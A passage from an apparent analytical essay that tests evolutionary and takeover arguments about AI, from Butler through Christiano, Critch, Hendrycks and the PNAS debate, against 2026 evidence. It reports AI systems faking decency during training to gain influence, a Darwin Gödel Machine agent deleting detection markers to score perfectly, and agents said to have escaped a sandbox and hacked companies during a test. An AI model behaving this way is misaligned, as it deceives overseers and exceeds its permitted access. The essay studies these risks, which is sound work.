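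The other danger comes from selection. Training tries out a huge number of policies, or ways of deciding what to do, and keeps those that score well. A policy that understood its situation and sought influence would score well, because a high score is how a system gets deployed and gains influence. Training would therefore keep it, just as it would keep a policy that did what people wanted.

Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, whereas the goal its designers intended is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, so it might arrive at a roughly decent one before any policy is clever enough to fake decency. Once influence-seeking systems exist, they are hard to remove, because giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best strategy.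 Such systems would be useful and harmless until a war or some other shock made many of them fail together, and people could not recover control.

In 1997 Kevin Warwick argued that machines might acquire a will to survive through selection, but he did not show that people would fail to notice. Christiano gave a reason why people might not notice. His argument also applies within a single laboratory, because the competition is between policies during training, not between finished machines.

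### Companies that no longer need people

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) moved the competition back to the economy. Critch imagines software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, and eventually they form a "production web" that can mine, build and sell without outside help. They retire their human workers on generous terms and sell people very cheap goods. By the time everyone realises that these companies are not preserving what humans need, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

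Critch tells three versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and in the third the banks automate instead of being bypassed. All three end the same way because competitive pressure drives events, whoever takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where different people lead at different times and anyone who wanders off soon catches up. Correcting or closing one company would therefore achieve little, so Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as making each system safe.

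This is Butler's argument that owners dare not fall behind, except that the owners are gradually removed. Commenters objected that the companies' board members would not want to die either. They argued that if each company's software honestly served its board, it would warn the board of what was coming, and a few powerful governments could force everyone to stop.

They also thought that looking after people would cost very little. Suppose ruthless companies reinvest 99% of their income, considerate ones reinvest 95%, and growth rates are proportional to reinvestment. By the time the ruthless companies have grown 10,000-fold, the considerate ones will have grown about 6,900-fold. That leaves governments a long time to act. But in Critch's third version, countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind countries with looser ones. When some people finally ask for a shutdown, governments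 find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended this reasoning to governments and culture. They argue that people influence large institutions partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot run without them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, an institution can neglect people without harming itself. Culture may change in the same way once ideas no longer need human minds to spread. People's loss of influence in one area can also reinforce their loss in others, since companies with more economic power can influence laws and public opinion.

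In Butler's 1863 letter, the machines treat people well because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues describe how that protection could disappear even if no AI system seeks power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote, and public opposition has slowed profitable technologies before. But voters would have to slow AI while they still had enough power to do so.

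### Hendrycks's argument, and how much of it Butler had

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the most explicitly Darwinian case in 2023. It has six steps, most of which Butler had at least in part:

| Step in Hendrycks's argument | Did Butler have it? |
|---|---|
| 1. AI systems differ, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. | Yes, for engines. |
| 2. Competition makes companies and countries hand more decisions to AI and drop the checks that slow it down. | Mostly. Butler's owners must improve their machines or be ruined, and people give machines more power to regulate themselves. |
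| 3. Systems that deceive, seek power and treat rules loosely do better than the rest, so they spread. | No. Butler's machines spread because they are useful. |
| 4. These systems become so entangled in power grids, finance and private life that people struggle to switch them off. | Yes, for steam engines, though they do not resist. |
| 5. AI systems design their successors, and generations become so short that the first designers' intentions stop mattering. | In part. Butler feared the speed of change and thought machines might one day reproduce by themselves. |
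| 6. Humanity loses control of its future to systems with little regard for it. | In part. Butler expected machines to rule but to look after people. |

Hendrycks defines the similarity in step 1 broadly. Developers who train a new model from scratch still reuse designs, data and training methods that worked before, so the new model resembles earlier ones even though nobody copied them.

Step 3 is the main addition, and it needs the most support. Hendrycks compares an AI agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second has all the options of the first plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes do better. But the illegal options are worth having only if they earn more than they cost in fines and lost customers, which depends on how often the agent gets caught.

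Hendrycks calls the successful systems "selfish", meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, and a gene for sparing all cubs would soon die out. An AI system that replaces a worker often counts as selfish too. The power loom was also selfish by this standard, so it takes a further argument to show that selfish systems will deceive and seek power.

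One of Hendrycks's own examples suggests that selection can also serve people, by favoring products that work better for them. Microsoft made its browser, Internet Explorer, hard to avoid, but users found it slow and insecure and left it for Google's Chrome. Microsoft later built a browser on the same foundations as Chrome. But users can easily tell when a browser is slow, and they may find it much harder to tell when an adviser is misleading them.

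Hendrycks thinks people can still influence the outcome. He suggests giving AI systems better motives, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. Careful designers cannot solve the problem alone, because less ethically constrained systems built by others may outcompete theirs.

### Dogs, wolves and chatbots

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses a definition of natural selection broad enough to include dog breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody does the selecting.

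They borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea that populations can be more or less Darwinian. AI is far from the typical Darwinian case because engineers change it deliberately, sometimes in large leaps, developers borrow freely from one another, and, above all, people decide which systems to keep. A species is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated by this definition. GPT-4's makers built GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing with other models in the wild. Developers also have good reasons to weed out systems that deceive or disobey.

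Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe. An army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible.

Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI system that understands how people select it and hides its selfishness. They reply that this scenario is close to circular, because the system must already be selfish before it has a reason to hide anything. Christiano's argument weakens this reply, since training might by chance produce an influence-seeking policy that had no selfish ancestors. Boudry and Friederich could say that such a system would not be a product of Darwinian evolution, and they leave dangers of that kind aside. But then an AI system could count as domesticated because people select it, even if they can't see what they are selecting.

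### The exchange in PNAS

The dispute reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, warned about "evolvable AI". They meant AI systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". They separate breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Cheating and parasitism evolve readily in ecosystems, as they did in Tierra.

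They find the comparison with domestic animals less comforting than Boudry and Friederich do. Farmers bred cattle and maize for traits that didn't affect human control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that gives humans control over animals. The danger could also arise before AI matches human intelligence. Their example, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself. They also expect AI to evolve faster than living things because it can inherit acquired skills and design its own improvements, the two mechanisms that Lo and Zhao modelled.

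Their main recommendation is "absolute and complete" central human control over the reproduction of AI systems. They warn that imperfect control favours systems able to escape it, which is a good reason to act before any AI system reproduces freely. Imperfect controls can still be useful, though, just as antibiotics have saved a great many lives even though bacteria become resistant. Complete control would be hard when anyone can copy a published model.

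Boudry answered in PNAS in July with a commentary, "Domesticated, not feral". In a longer version of his case, he notes that people have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades without making them any harder to control. This shows that ability and a wish to dominate are separate. The example is weaker evidence about systems that can send messages, spend money or write programs, since a chess computer can only choose moves.

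Müller and colleagues had objected that nobody controls AI centrally, because users, hobbyists and criminals copy and modify published models. Boudry compares these people to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops without any common plan. Because their aims differ, a single selfish type is less likely to emerge. Some will breed AI to be addictive or to attack computers, but he blames such harm on human intentions, as with cigarettes.

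The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that takes a coding agent from its archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that its success depends largely on two sets of programming tasks that humans chose, so it is still a breeding programme. He is right that humans set the criteria. But the program also improves the agents' ability to modify themselves, so people are breeding for a skill that could matter if they ever lost control.

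### What a test can miss

In their reply, Müller and colleagues stood by their point that tests of behaviour can miss rare failures, even when people control the breeding. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has a 99% chance of finding no such failure, but a billion uses should produce about a thousand.

Müller and colleagues also appealed to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, they wanted governments to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They added that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, which would allow a shift from breeding to an ecosystem.

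Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that precaution has its own risks. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He grants that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, but doubts that machine learning experts are the best judges of whether machines will have aims of their own.

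Boudry concedes that people will probably have to judge AI by its behaviour, but points out that dog breeders succeeded that way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison overlooks that a company that misjudges a model may install the same flaw in millions of places on the same day, while a breeder's mistake with a puppy produces only one dangerous dog.

He also denies that language models really deceive anyone. In biology, deception helps the deceiver's genes spread, but a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether its lies succeed, so it only imitates deceptive people. This distinction matters for predicting what evolution will do, but it matters less to someone who acts on the false information, and imitated deception could still mislead the people who decide which models to keep.

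### An experiment with bankrupt calculators

Most of this dispute is about what selection would do to AI systems. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues tested this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). They gave arithmetic problems to 20 agents that ran on the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions that the language model had rewritten from those of one of the five most profitable agents. No agent knew the rules or how well it had done, so none could plan or scheme.

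In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In another, mistakes were free but agents paid one unit for every token they produced (a token is a short piece of text). In a third condition there was no money, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each condition ten times for 25 rounds:

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
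|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The token market drove out wordy agents. An agent that used 309 tokens every round would lose 209 units each time and go bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that used 160 would last until the seventeenth. The surviving instructions told agents to be "a silent calculator" and to show no reasoning. The model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, so accuracy collapsed as responses got shorter, even though the rules didn't reward mistakes. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

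Both sides can use this result. The market that punished mistakes produced accurate agents, as Boudry would expect when buyers reward what they want. The other market shows how selection for one trait can ruin another that goes unrewarded. That market resembles a business whose customers never check the answers, so it is a better guide to work that people can't easily verify than to arithmetic. The experiment doesn't show agents becoming selfish in the sense that worries Hendrycks, because they had no way to deceive, cooperate or resist replacement.

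### What both sides grant

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both hold that natural selection can act on software as well as living things, and that AI systems reproducing and competing without supervision would be dangerous. Both also think trying to eradicate such systems would favour those hardest to find. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and Müller and colleagues say that evolvable AI "may just be at the first steps".

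They disagree about how close the danger is and how bad it would be. Boudry expects somebody to let AI systems go feral eventually, by accident or on purpose, but predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt down the feral ones. He points out that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. But a competitor, unlike a parasite, can survive without the species it harms, and early humans drove many large animals to extinction. Boudry acknowledges those extinctions and replies that feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as people. That defence depends on the domesticated systems being as reliable as they seem, which Müller and colleagues doubt.

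Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complained that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems without a way to measure it. They would check whether a system can start copies of itself, pass on changes, generate variations, face selection and act on the outside world. They also want developers to keep records of descent for instructions, memories and modified models. The checks would help settle the argument about how far current systems are from evolvable AI, since a system might meet two of the five conditions one year and four the next.

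### Merging and handing over

Humans and AI might instead stop being separate competitors. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey distinguishes two kinds of major change in the history of life. Some change only how organisms store and pass on information, while others also create a new individual on which selection acts. An example of the second kind is when bacteria living inside other cells became mitochondria, which supply the cells with energy. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, asks whether humans could be approaching such a change. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that people and AI could become so interdependent that selection acts on the combination.

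This resembles Butler's "Lucubratio Ebria", which treated a person and their equipment as one evolving unit, but is more demanding. People now change AI systems almost as easily as they change phones, so a person and an assistant do not succeed or fail together over generations. They might if parents passed on AI systems that strongly affected how their children fared. Even then, a merger would not guarantee that both partners kept their independence. Mitochondria, for example, lost theirs and can no longer live outside the cell.

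Others welcome the prospect of AI succeeding humanity. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward and punishment), argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. He has since given four reasons for thinking it inevitable: humanity has no single authority that could prevent it, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time gain the most power and resources.

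The first reason is the absence of what Bostrom called a singleton, and the last is much the same as Moravec's forecast. Neither shows that the successors would be worth having. Hendrycks also expects power to pass to the machines that compete best unless people intervene, but he sees this as a reason to intervene.

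## Early claims about machine reproduction, selection and speed, tested against today's AI

It is too early to check Sutton's forecast of succession, but older forecasts have had between 26 years (Joy's) and 163 years (Butler's) to come true. Most are about who makes new machines, who selects among them and how fast they change.

### What counts as a successful prediction

Anyone who searches old books for passages that resemble the present will find some. Suppose a writer makes twenty unrelated forecasts, each with a 30% chance of coming true. On average, six will come true, and the chance of at least one success is over 99.9%. A reader who quotes only the successes will make the writer's forecasts look more accurate than they were.

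A fairer rule is to credit a prediction only if it was specific, was not already true when it was made, and could have turned out false. Butler's claim that machines reproduce through people fails this test because it accurately described his own time; people were already building engines in 1863. His suggestion that machines might one day develop reproductive organs of their own also fails, because it had no date and so nothing that has happened since could prove it wrong.

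The treatise in *Erewhon* deserves credit for anticipating machines that hear by themselves and have a speech as intricate as ours. No such machines existed in 1872, and engineers might never have managed to build them. But Butler had told Darwin that the theory was absurd, so the treatise's success doesn't show that Butler had good judgement.

### Who makes the next generation

Butler thought people made the next generation of machines, while Good expected machines to design their own successors. Both now happen at the leading AI companies. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes there still need a person to steer or contribute. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026),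 although AI was taking over some parts of the work.

AI can write most of the code for a new model without speeding up the model's development very much. Suppose writing code takes 30% of development time, and AI makes this part ten times faster. Development would still take 73% as long as before. Even if writing the code took no time, the remaining work would take 70% of the original time.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more excited. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) covers an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next systems, although "recursive self-improvement" suggests a machine that uses each improvement to improve itself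 further. Such help could be a major factor in progress and still leave people in charge of most of the work, so the interview doesn't contradict the October report as directly as it seems to.

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers take AI's growing part in research as evidence that full automation is coming. It is some evidence, but companies probably automate the easiest tasks first. If so, the time taken to automate the first half of the work is a poor guide to how long the second half will take.

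The Darwin Gödel Machine is a small example of programs that produce their own next generation. It is named after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs usually can't be found, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests. Over many rounds, its coding agents' best score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%.

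This only partly fits Good's description of a machine that designs a better machine. The agents improved the tools and instructions around a language model, but not the model itself. People had trained the model, and training is the most expensive part of making an AI system.

AI models have also copied themselves in tests. But copying a machine doesn't improve it, and making a better one is usually much harder.

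Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing data come from tests of what AI can do, which may not reflect how much real work it has taken over. A more direct test would be to have AI systems develop a new flagship model without human help, from first proposal to finished product. Researchers could compare it with a model that people had helped to develop using the same computing power. If the two were equally good, people would no longer be a necessary part of the machines' reproductive system, at least for software. If the model developed without people were much worse, Butler's description would still hold.

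### Who selects

AI systems could design all their successors while people still decided which ones to keep. The Darwin Gödel Machine divides the work in roughly this way. Its agents can rewrite their own code, but they cannot change how the program picks parents or maintains its archive of agents. The researchers fixed those rules and left the possibility of changing them for later work. Under the current rules, the program also picks parents that are not the current best, because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants.

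Other researchers have since changed both parts of the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants. By that measure, an agent that scores 40% but whose descendants reach 55% is a better parent than one that scores 45% and whose descendants reach 46%. Cattle breeders similarly judge a bull by how much milk its daughters give. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two further systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This gives the programs more control over variation, but people can still control selection by writing the tests and deleting the results.

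Selection is much less centralised on Hugging Face, where thousands of developers adapt one another's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* follows one family that starts with a language model from IBM. Only two of the original's 18 direct offspring have offspring of their own, but the family includes 147 models over five generations.

AI models pass on their traits less faithfully than most animals do. In about 320,000 pairs of parent and offspring models, 15% of the offspring had a different licence (the legal terms on which other people may use the model) from their parent. At that rate, a licence has about a 44% chance of lasting five generations unchanged. The model's listed task changed in 23% of pairs, for example from translating text to generating it.

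These changes tend to run in one direction. When the licences are arranged in the order that best fits the data, 84% of licence changes go the same way along it, broadly from restrictive terms to looser ones. For tasks the figure is 95%. Models also tend to lose languages from one generation to the next and end up supporting mainly English.

Common habits among developers would also explain why, on average, two offspring of the same model resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Random changes would have the opposite effect. If a parent has 100 features and each offspring differs from it in ten chosen at random, the two offspring will usually differ from each other in nearly twenty. If developers all tend to make the same ten changes, each offspring still differs from the parent in about ten features, but the two hardly differ from each other.

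Marshall imagined accidental variation, so this is not the kind of evolution he had in mind. A consistent trend from parent to offspring also doesn't require selection. Suppose two licences are equally common and models with either one leave equally many offspring, but 15% of the offspring of models with the first licence switch to the second. The second licence's share then rises from 50% to 57.5% in one generation. In the Price equation, all of this change belongs to D, the difference between offspring and their parents.

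People make each of these decisions, but nobody chose their combined result, and the original developers have little control over it. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement. Yet when the licence changes, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, two common licences with no such requirement. An offspring's description is also, on average, about half as long as its parent's. This puts Hugging Face somewhere between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios.

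*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, however, compares models by their labels and descriptions rather than by the numbers that determine their behaviour. A change of licence, for example, does not make a model harder to control. The study is good evidence of descent with modification and of trends that nobody planned, but it neither supports nor undermines Hendrycks's claim that selection favours deceptive systems.

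Researchers could use the same records to test for selection by checking whether models with a particular feature leave more descendants. They would need to distinguish this from developers tending to add the feature to whatever models they adapt. Showing that people had lost control of selection would require stronger evidence, such as an AI system that kept spreading and changing after its developers and the owners of the computers it ran on had tried to remove it.

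### How fast machines can change

Lo and Zhao use a simple model to quantify Farmer and Belin's prediction that artificial organisms would evolve much faster than natural ones. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and every individual bets on one of them. Those who bet correctly have offspring, and the others have none. A lineage whose members all bet the same way dies out the first time they are wrong. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run therefore divides its bets in proportion to how often each state occurs.

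Suppose that the first state used to occur 40% of the time and now occurs 60% of the time. Almost everybody still places 40% of their bets on it. If p is the right proportion and f is the proportion a lineage actually uses, its loss of growth per generation is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

With p = 0.6 and f = 0.4, this comes to 0.081, so the old way of betting falls behind by about 8% a generation. For small errors, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so reducing the error to a tenth reduces the loss to about a hundredth.

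In their simulations, Lo and Zhao assumed that one individual in 10,000 already bet correctly when the environment changed. They then compared three ways for the population to adapt:

| Way of adapting | What happens in each generation | Generations until the loss falls to 1% of its initial level |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The lineage that bets correctly grows faster than the rest | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The rest also learn, which closes a tenth of the remaining gap | 22 |
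| Agent-directed | The rest try out a modified version of themselves, which closes up to half of the gap, and then learn | 6.2 |

The Darwinian population is slow because the correct lineage has to grow from 0.01% of the population to about 90%. The Lamarckian figure follows because the gap remaining after 22 generations is 0.9²², or about a tenth of the original, and the square of a tenth is 1%.

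With these numbers, learning has to close more than about 7.8% of the gap in each generation to beat natural selection in the long run. Slower learning can still be ahead at first, because selection has little effect until a rare lineage spreads.

An agent that tries ten modified versions in each generation instead of one needs 3.9 generations to adapt instead of 6.2, but each generation may take longer. If the agent tests its versions one after another, and each test takes as long as a round of learning, a generation lasts two rounds with one version and eleven with ten. Adaptation then takes about as long as 12 rounds with one version and 43 with ten, compared with 22 for learning alone.

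Agents that search in parallel avoid this delay. Lo and Zhao's example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents that shared their findings reached a solution in roughly 88 hours. They spent another 17 hours putting the proof into a form that a computer could check. This shows how fast a search can go when AI systems generate the variants, though the agents were improving a proof rather than themselves.

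The proof checker matters because the results of a fast search depend on the accuracy of the test that guides it. Suppose the evaluator in Lo and Zhao's model wrongly gives the highest score for placing 50% of bets on the first state, when the correct share is 60%. The agents approach 50% as quickly as they would have approached 60%, and trying more versions gets them there sooner. Their scores keep improving, but they still lose about 2% of growth in every generation.

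Natural selection can eventually correct this mistake, because the lineage that bets correctly has more offspring whatever the evaluator prefers. But if that lineage starts as one in 10,000 of the population, it needs about 450 generations to reach half, and if it doesn't exist, nothing in the model corrects the mistake. An AI company that used the same faulty test both to improve its models and to decide which ones to sell would also lack this correction, at least until customers noticed the results.

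The Darwin Gödel Machine made an error of this kind. Lo and Zhao recount that the researchers tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect such claims, without fixing the underlying problem.

Lo and Zhao have shown that Farmer and Belin's reasoning can work, but not that their forecast came true. In the model, every modification points towards the target and only its size is uncertain, whereas real changes to software often make it worse. The results are also in generations, not months or years.

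A more informative test would hold computing power constant and measure how long successive generations of AI take to achieve improvements of similar size. Intervals that kept shrinking over several generations, with AI doing more of the design work each time, would support Good's intelligence explosion. Steady or lengthening intervals would count against it. So far the published evidence points to steady progress. According to Decrypt, Google's internal index of AI capability has risen at a constant rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

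### How the early predictions scored

| Writer | What came true | What did not, or has not yet |
|---|---|---|
| Butler (1863–1872) | Machines that hear and speak | Machines with reproductive organs of their own (no date given) |
| Marshall (about 1867) | Machines that learn language, arithmetic and geometry by strengthening connections | Physical machines that make slightly varying copies and evolve by natural selection |
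| Von Neumann (1948) | A machine can reproduce by both following and copying a description of itself, as cells turned out to do | A factory that builds a complete copy of itself from raw materials |
| Good (1965) | AI that helps design better AI | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000; an intelligence explosion |
| Drexler (1986) | None of his claims about replicators | Molecular replicators, runaway or otherwise |
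| Farmer and Belin (1990) | Computers as powerful as their estimate of the brain by 2025 | Artificial organisms that control their own evolution (not due before 2040) |
| Joy (2000) | AI capable of difficult intellectual work | A robot species that makes evolved copies of itself |

Some of the successes deserve less credit than others. Computers passed Farmer and Belin's estimate of the brain's power well before 2025, but Farmer and Belin were extending a decades-old trend, and the brain may do more than they assumed. Marshall's success is more impressive because he had no trend to extend in 1867. However, he was describing what a machine could do and did not predict that anyone would build it.

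Drexler's warning about molecular replicators is the hardest claim to assess because nobody has built one to test it. The absence of such replicators does not show that an escape would be harmless, but it does count against people who treated runaway replicators as a danger for the early twenty-first century.

Software copies itself much more easily than robots do, partly because people have already built hundreds of millions of computers and connected them to electricity. These computers give software something close to the unlimited supply of ready-made parts that von Neumann assumed, while robots have no comparable supply.

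AI can now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but it has not led to a robot species, which Joy considered only a small further step. Joy expected sufficiently powerful computers by 2030, so the forecast has four years left.

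## Early claims about dependence, displacement and machine minds, tested against today's AI

Dependence on machines is harder to recognise than a robot species would be, because people who rely on a machine by choice behave much like people who can't do without it, until somebody tries to switch it off. This section scores claims by the same rule as before.

### Do people serve the machines?

In Butler's 1863 letter, people end up feeding, repairing and building machines that rule them. AI data centres now use memory chips that would otherwise go into phones and computers, and builders who could be working on other projects. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, connects this kind of effort to Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction that a machine with a fixed goal would protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources. Estep argues that today's leading models have no such goal, because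 each user brings a different one, and a model holds goals only "as a river contains water". But the companies that own the models guard them against theft and interference, improve them, and buy chips and energy for them, which is most of what Omohundro expected machines to do for themselves. Estep expects control to pass gradually to AI as a result.

Butler had described the same division of labour, in which people struggle on the machines' behalf. But farmers do the same for wheat, and they would plant something else if wheat stopped being profitable. AI's large share of the world's chips shows that customers and investors want it. To show that people serve AI, one would need evidence that they keep supplying it after it stops benefiting them. Some people already want to stop supplying it. Guggenheim reported in *AI's Economic Reckoning* (July 2026) that the push for a moratorium on data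 centres was becoming mainstream among Democrats in Congress.

A small dispute over one model comes closer to what Butler had in mind. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to the older model and campaigned to keep it, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. People secured the model's return without any action by the model itself. They acted partly out of affection, whereas Butler expected machines to spread because they were useful. OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026 despite further protests, so the users' attachment only delayed its removal.

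### Can people stop?

Kaczynski predicted that switching the machines off would eventually amount to suicide. That is not true of today's AI. Hospitals, banks and power grids operated without language models until a few years ago, and most of the people who ran them then are still working.

Butler's treatise also claims that no owner can hold back alone without losing out. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training models. This is some evidence that one company can stop for a while, at least after a scare.

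A week later, employees of competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that the signers included senior executives. Willison (2026) put the number of signers at 1,324 and said they were concerned about intense competitive pressure while automation is speeding up AI research. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

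A simple example shows why such tools could matter. Suppose that two laboratories each gain 2 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gains nothing and its rival gains 3. Racing pays better whatever the other laboratory does, so both race and gain 1 instead of 2. Now suppose that they agree to slow down and that inspectors have a chance q of catching a cheat before it gets ahead, in which case both go back to racing. On average, cheating gains

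3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q,

which is less than 2 if q is more than one half. Inspections could therefore hold an agreement together even if they missed many violations, although they would have to be much better if cheating gained a laboratory 10 instead of 3.

The statement supports Butler's account of competition, since people who build the machines say they feel the pressure he described. It doesn't show that they are unable to stop. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers want to prepare ways of coordinating in future and are not asking anyone to slow down now. Their request is much milder than Joy's call in 2000 to give up the most dangerous technologies.

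The AI Safety Newsletter reported that over 50,000 people had signed a Future of Life Institute open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, but companies have continued to develop more capable models. The US Congress has also not passed any of the bills before it that would let the government restrain the most advanced AI. Both facts fit Butler's prediction only loosely, because most signatories don't own AI companies and Congress often takes years to pass any law.

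A better test would be an agreement that limited AI development and cost its members money. If rival countries kept to it for several years, Butler's treatise would be wrong about AI. The treatise would be right if they abandoned the agreement for fear of falling behind, even though they wanted to keep it and could detect cheating. To test Kaczynski's claim, hospitals and banks could work without AI for a day each year and record what goes wrong. A longer list each year would show dependence increasing before it became irreversible.

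### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

Kaczynski's prediction will become more plausible if people forget how to work without AI, as Forster's characters forgot how to mend their Machine. The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. Four centres in Poland began using AI to detect growths partway through the study, which ran from September 2021 to March 2022, but doctors still carried out some colonoscopies unaided. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards.

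Chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from slight to severe. After the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. That would lower a 28.4% chance of finding one to about 21.5%.

But something other than AI could have changed at the same time. A heavier workload, for example, might have left doctors less time to look. A comparison group of centres that never adopted AI would have helped to rule this out, but the study had none. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

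Even if AI caused the result, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that overreliance on AI might be partly responsible. A doctor used to having a machine point things out may look less carefully, and might recover within weeks of losing the machine. Forster's characters had forgotten what to do, which takes much longer to correct. A few months of data cannot separate the two explanations. However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors can learn from detection software over time.

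Researchers could settle the question by randomly choosing which hospitals adopt AI first. They would test every doctor's unaided detection at regular intervals for several years, then withdraw the AI and measure how quickly detection recovered.

### Is work disappearing, and whose goes first?

Eliot's Theophrastus expected most people to run out of work, leaving only a few thinkers busy. Work has not disappeared so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could do or speed up their tasks. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs.

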